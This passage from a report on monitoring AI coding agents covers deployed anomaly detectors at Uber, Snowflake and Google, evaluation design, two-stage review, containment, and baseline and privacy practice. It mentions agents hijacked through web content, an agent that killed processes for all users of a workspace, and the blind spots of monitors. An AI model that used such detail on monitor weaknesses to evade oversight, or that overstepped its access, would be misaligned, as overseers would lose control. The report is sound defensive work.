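Canale's main measure, the share of attacks found within a fixed number of false alarms a day, also suits baselines. A detector can't score well on it by flagging everything. It also shows the effect of growth, because the same staff in a company ten times as large would find only half as large a share of attacks.

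### Two detectors at work

Results from detectors in use at companies are rare. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that has run at Uber for more than ten months and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens the sessions, and another examines the suspicious ones using company policies, source code and information about known attacks. Analysts then review the alerts.

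The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 49% to be false. They labelled the other 17% true but not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. So about half of ADR's alerts were right if the aim is to detect attack-like behaviour, and about a third if the aim is to find real problems.

On its own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. These results don't necessarily conflict with Uber's. Even with no false alarms in 260 tasks, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.1%, or more than 100 false alerts in 10,000 sessions. Uber's harmless sessions may also be harder than the benchmark's, since many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases.

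The 34% also doesn't show how well ADR would detect hijacked agents. The most common true alerts were for exposed passwords and keys. Li and colleagues say these exposures occur relatively often, while most other kinds of attack are extremely rare. Precision for the rarer attacks could be far lower.

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged.

| Finding | Sessions |
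|---|---|
| Confirmed problem | 21 |
| Possible problem | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed, and the figure would rise to just 8% if all 28 unresolved cases were real. Most of the other flags were for legitimate jobs that looked risky, such as security reviews, permission checks and fixing broken environments. Snowflake warns that the 3.4% figure is not the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

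In another account of the detector, Snowflake describes a trial on about 12,000 sessions from its engineers. The detector flagged three people, and one case was real. An agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. One in three is far better than 3.4%, but three cases are too few to estimate the true share. In the same account, Snowflake says the detector now flags fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 sessions a day, or fewer than 36, but does not say what share of those flags are right.

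Snowflake also tested the detector on about 6,000 sessions from its security testers. The detector at first found risky activity by every tester, but it raised no alerts once it accounted for what they were permitted to do. A baseline alone is unlikely to eliminate these alerts, because a record of past behaviour does not contain permissions.

Neither deployment tests baselines, because both detectors use language models to judge what an agent did rather than how far it departed from its past or its peers. The harmless sessions they misclassified would probably deviate from a baseline too. Salesforce does use baselines, but its team was still working on a way to record whether each alert was correct when it described the system in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*.

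### The test that is missing

No published test appears to score labelled coding-agent sessions against both the agent's own history and a cohort, so whether using both works better than using either alone is still a guess.

The right number of alerts is hard to determine because there is no reliable record of which sessions were harmful and when the work or the software changed. Sessions themselves are plentiful. *TraceDance*, for example, analysed 252,557 from six weeks.

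A useful test would score sessions that came after the ones used to build the baselines. For example, researchers could build the baselines from three months of sessions, fix the thresholds and then score the next three months. If they split the sessions at random instead, the baselines would include sessions from after each software update, so updates would cause few false alerts in the test but many in real use.

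The scoring period should include real model releases, software updates and changes of task, and the results should show the false alerts around each one separately, because an overall average can hide them. A detector that flags 0.2% of harmless sessions in eleven ordinary weeks and 10% in the week after a release averages about 1% over the twelve weeks.

Real attacks are too rare to provide enough examples. If one session in 1,000 is bad, it would take 100,000 sessions to collect 100 bad ones. The researchers would have to stage attacks and faults at random times, using the same repositories and software as the ordinary sessions. With 100 staged attacks, they could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. The formula would then give the precision at any prevalence. Since the researchers choose which attacks to stage, they should report a separate detection rate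 for each type.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions is a poor way to find missed attacks. In the 10,000-session example, the detector misses only two bad sessions each day, and a random sample of 500 unflagged sessions has about a 10% chance of including either. Snowflake used a more practical method in its trial, where three language models read every session and the cases on which they disagreed went to people. But this method will miss anything that all three models overlook.

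The harmless sessions should be chosen and labelled as carefully as the attacks. They should include incident repairs, database migrations and authorised security tests, and the people who label them should not see the detector's scores. The false-positive rate has to be very low, so the test needs many such sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 of them even if the detector raised no false alarms, and more if the sessions came from only a few agents.

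The test should compare the agent's own history alone, the cohort alone and both together, with and without separate baselines for each task. It should also include two simpler methods, a list of servers the agent has never contacted and a language model that checks each action against the request. Every method should raise the same number of alerts. If the list of new servers finds as many attacks as the full system, the company doesn't need to build the rest.

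The results should also include how many alerts a reviewer can check in an hour and how many real problems those checks find. Suppose each alert takes five minutes. Checking the detector's 8 true and 100 false alerts a day would take nine hours and find about 0.9 real problems an hour. A stricter threshold that caught 40% of bad sessions and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would produce 4 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. Checking them would take 70 minutes and find about 3.4 real problems an hour, but six bad sessions a day would be missed instead of two. A company with one part-time reviewer would have to accept the extra misses, because that person couldn't do nine hours of review a day.

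The researchers should also time reviewers with and without an explanation of each alert, since a bare score takes longer to check.

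## What should follow an alert?

An alert shows only that a session was unusual. A person or another program still has to find out what happened, choose a response and use the result to improve the baseline.

### A cheap score first, then a careful reading

Reading every session closely takes a lot of time or compute, so a common design has two stages. First, a statistical score that is quick to compute flags unusual sessions. A language model or a person then reads those sessions alongside the user's request, the agent's permissions and the outcome of the work.

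Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, works roughly this way. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight models scan the records for outliers, then a language model reads the flagged sessions and explains its verdict in plain language. A third layer can examine individual tool calls.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails and no call breaks an explicit policy, but the first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports "resource exhaustion"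 with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends steps such as limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

The score shows only that there were many similar calls, and the second stage adds an interpretation. But a stock controller preparing an annual count might be entitled to the whole catalogue, and the example doesn't mention the user's job or permissions. The 95% also means little until a company has checked whether about 95 in 100 such findings are right.

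Anthropic has measured a two-stage check on single actions, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In this mode, a language model reviews risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions the first flagged.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
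|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also dismissed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The sample contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose a second stage did equally well on whole sessions at the invented company with 10,000 sessions a day. The company's 8 true alerts and 100 false ones would become about 7 true and 5 false. But the two bad sessions that the first stage missed would stay undetected, because nobody would read them. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging sessions and leave the second to remove the false alarms.

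A company can also have a language model review sessions without waiting for an unusual score. IT Brief UK describes a system at OpenAI that reviews the company's own coding agents within 30 minutes of an interaction ending and sends suspicious cases to people. This costs more than reviewing only sessions with unusual scores, and it exposes more of the developers' text to review.

### Closing an alert too soon

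Language models reviewing alerts can dismiss real attacks too readily. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five model-based reviewers on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario on a company network, 225 of which came from the attack. The reviewers could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst, but even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

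Four of the five reviewers dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches found nothing. Having a model review its own decision also did more harm than good. One such method corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one model proposes a decision, a second separately challenges it, and a third judges the evidence, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, the test was easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The separate challenge is still a sensible precaution, but the 3.1% miss rate may not carry over to agent sessions.

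### What a useful alert contains

Security analysts interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said they often couldn't identify a false positive without knowing what a machine was for or whether its traffic served the business. Extra context can help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tests a tool that suggests what context to check, and reports 35% to 80% fewer false positives on one dataset with simulated analysts.

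An alert about an agent should show which features changed, which baseline was used and how many past sessions that baseline draws on. It should also show what the agent's peers did that week and any recent change of task, model or harness.

For user accounts, Microsoft already records which comparison made an action stand out, and it documents how many days of history each comparison uses. "Uncommon for this user" uses 10 days, while the peer comparison for the same action uses 180. An agent that runs twice a week would have only about three sessions in 10 days, so the number of sessions matters more than the number of days.

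By contrast, Google Cloud's documented record for an agent anomaly has fields for a confidence score, the detectors that fired and the relevant parts of the trace, but none for a baseline or peer group.

*Insights Generator* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing problems in agent traces, rates confidence as high with more than 100 traces, medium with 20 to 100 and low with fewer than 20. These thresholds are rules of thumb, but labelling the evidence this way would stop a percentile based on eight sessions from looking as reliable as one based on 200.

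### An alert for the invented agent

Suppose the developer had asked the invented agent to find out why customers were not receiving their invoices. The alert for its latest session, with all details invented, could look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Main reason | 12 calls to one server that neither this agent nor its 30 peers had contacted before |
| Tool mix | Network 15% (usually 2%), shell 35% (usually 18%), in the top 3% of 200 past sessions |
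| Peers this week | Typical change 0.02 bits, against 0.088 for this agent |
| Task | Incident repair, labelled from the request. Tool mix is ordinary compared with 20 past repairs |
| Software | New model since the last session. Shell share rose by 12 points in 15 upgraded peers |
| Confidence | High for the overall history, medium for incident repairs. All past sessions used the old model |
| Still unknown | Who runs the server, and what the agent sent to it |

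Either the task or the new model could explain the shell calls, so the reviewer can quickly set them aside, but neither explains the server. With the invented rates used earlier, the chance of a hijack given calls like these is about 17%.

The next step is to find where the server's address first appears in the trace. Suppose it comes from the company's own configuration files in 60% of harmless sessions with this kind of alert but only 3% of hijacked ones. Finding it there would divide the odds of a hijack by 20, lowering the probability from 17% to about 1%. If the calls only downloaded email delivery records, the reviewer could close the alert.

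Suppose instead that the address first appears in a web page the agent read, which happens in 10% of the harmless sessions and 90% of the hijacked ones. The probability that the session was hijacked would rise to 64%. The reviewer should then block the server while checking whether the agent opened any keys or customer data before the calls.

If the session log shows no upload, the reviewer should check the network logs, since a script's connections may appear only there. If the network logs are missing, the reviewer should record the result as "unresolved".

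### Matching the response to the cost of error

| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the log | Almost none | A modest deviation with no sensitive action |
| Question to the user | A few minutes, and less attention to later questions | An unclear purpose and little immediate danger |
| Withheld permission | The agent may not finish the task | Possible harm by one route, such as the network |
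| Stopped session and revoked credentials | Lost work and delays to other jobs | Strong evidence of serious, continuing harm |

A response is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the session is harmful, *H* is the damage the response would prevent and *C* is its cost if the session is harmless. At the invented agent's 17%, *H* has to be about five times *C*. If blocking the unknown server would cost the developer ten minutes, it is worth doing to prevent 50 minutes' worth of damage. A full shutdown that cost four hours would have to prevent 20 hours' worth.

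AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends automatic isolation within minutes once an anomaly passes a set severity. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations as evidence. It then revokes the agent's credentials and notifies any workflows that depend on it. Stopping the process isn't enough, because somebody could restart it with the same permissions. AWS warns against relying on manual quarantine, which can leave an affected agent running for hours. It also advises requiring more than one person to authorise the agent's return.

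This makes sense for an agent that is sending out customer data. But if the invented company isolated every session its first stage flagged, it would shut down about 100 harmless sessions a day. AWS's own operations guidance is more selective. It recommends human review for behavioural anomalies and immediate escalation only for those relevant to security.

The case for human confirmation is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), guidance on AI agents from several government agencies recommends human review or approval for high-impact actions. People can also know things that aren't in the logs, such as a new contract with the company that runs the unknown server.

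However, people approve routine requests too easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

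Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The result also covers routine prompts, not rare alerts that come with an explanation. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

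A reasonable compromise is to automate narrow steps that are easy to undo and ask a person before taking broader ones. The harness could block the unknown server at once and let the rest of the repair continue while the developer answers a question. It should ask that question outside the agent's session, so that a hijacked agent can't rewrite it or answer it.

Anthropic uses a similar approach in auto mode. After a block, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer method, so most false alarms lead to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software brings in a person. If nobody is available, as in an automated job, it ends the process.

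The possible responses also depend on when the alert arrives. Google's detector works outside the live session, so it can't delay the action it is analysing, although an application can use a finding to block later calls. Many coding sessions last only a few minutes, and a review half an hour later would be too late to stop a leak in one of them. The useful response by then is to replace any exposed keys. A check for new servers can run before the first call, but a score based on the whole session's tool mix has to wait until the session ends.

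### Using reviews to update the baseline

Only sessions that the team judges normal should enter the baseline, because misconduct in the baseline will make later misconduct look ordinary. But leaving out every flagged session makes the baseline too narrow. Suppose a feature follows a normal curve and the team flags values more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. This rule flags 4.6% of harmless sessions. If the team rebuilds the baseline without the flagged sessions, the standard deviation shrinks by 12% and the same rule flags 7.9%. After a second rebuild it flags 10%, although the agent hasn't changed.

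After review, harmless sessions should return to the baseline under the right task label. If the team has time to review only 20 of 100 flagged sessions, it should pick them at random and count each harmless one five times, so that they also represent the harmless ones among the 80 it didn't review. It can investigate the most alarming sessions separately. Sessions with confirmed misconduct should stay out of the baseline, and unresolved sessions need a date for a second review.

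Reviewers may also want to add an exception so that the same alert doesn't return. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of such exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file path just by choosing a suitable filename.

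Old exceptions aren't necessarily bad, and these were public rules rather than agent baselines. But exceptions seem likely to build up in the same way wherever they are easy to add and nobody is responsible for removing them. If the unknown server turns out to be legitimate, the invented company should permit downloads from it during incident repairs for, say, 90 days. A permanent exception for all traffic to that server would also allow uploads of stolen data.

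### The developer's privacy

A coding agent's baseline also records the habits of the developer using it. The traces can show when the developer works and whether their prompts express confusion or frustration. They may also indicate the developer's skill, since the number of actions per prompt tends to rise with expertise.

When such records concern identifiable workers in the UK, they are covered by *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO tells employers to define a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means and keep personal data no longer than necessary. Employers must assess the impact in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk, and the ICO advises doing so even when the risk is lower. Consent is usually a poor legal basis, because workers may feel unable to refuse.

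The ICO also warns about "function creep", the gradual spread of data to new uses. In its example, an employer that collects network connection data to see whether an office has enough desks should not reuse it to manage performance without a new legal basis and justification. A company that collects agent traces for security should likewise keep them out of performance reviews. Otherwise, an experienced developer who takes on the hardest repairs could look worse because their sessions are the most unusual.

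The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 September, defines workplace monitoring broadly enough to include many of these systems. Its draft principles, which were proposals and not new law, favour aggregated data where that is enough and call for a manager to consider the context before acting on an automated flag about a worker.

A commentary in CPO Magazine describes teams that hesitate to monitor agents at all because it might look like surveillance of employees. Without monitoring, nobody would see what agents do with their access to sensitive systems.

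Two-stage review can reduce the intrusion. The first stage needs only counts, categories and destinations. Reviewers can then read the text of only the flagged sessions, with the developer's name hidden until they need to ask the developer a question. Google's system protects privacy less than this, because Google Cloud requires customers to log prompts and responses before it will monitor an agent.

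The team can delete most full traces after a short period and keep the summary counts for the baseline. Developers should be able to see and correct their agent's alerts, as the ICO advises for monitoring results in general. The developer may be the only person who knows why the agent contacted a particular server.
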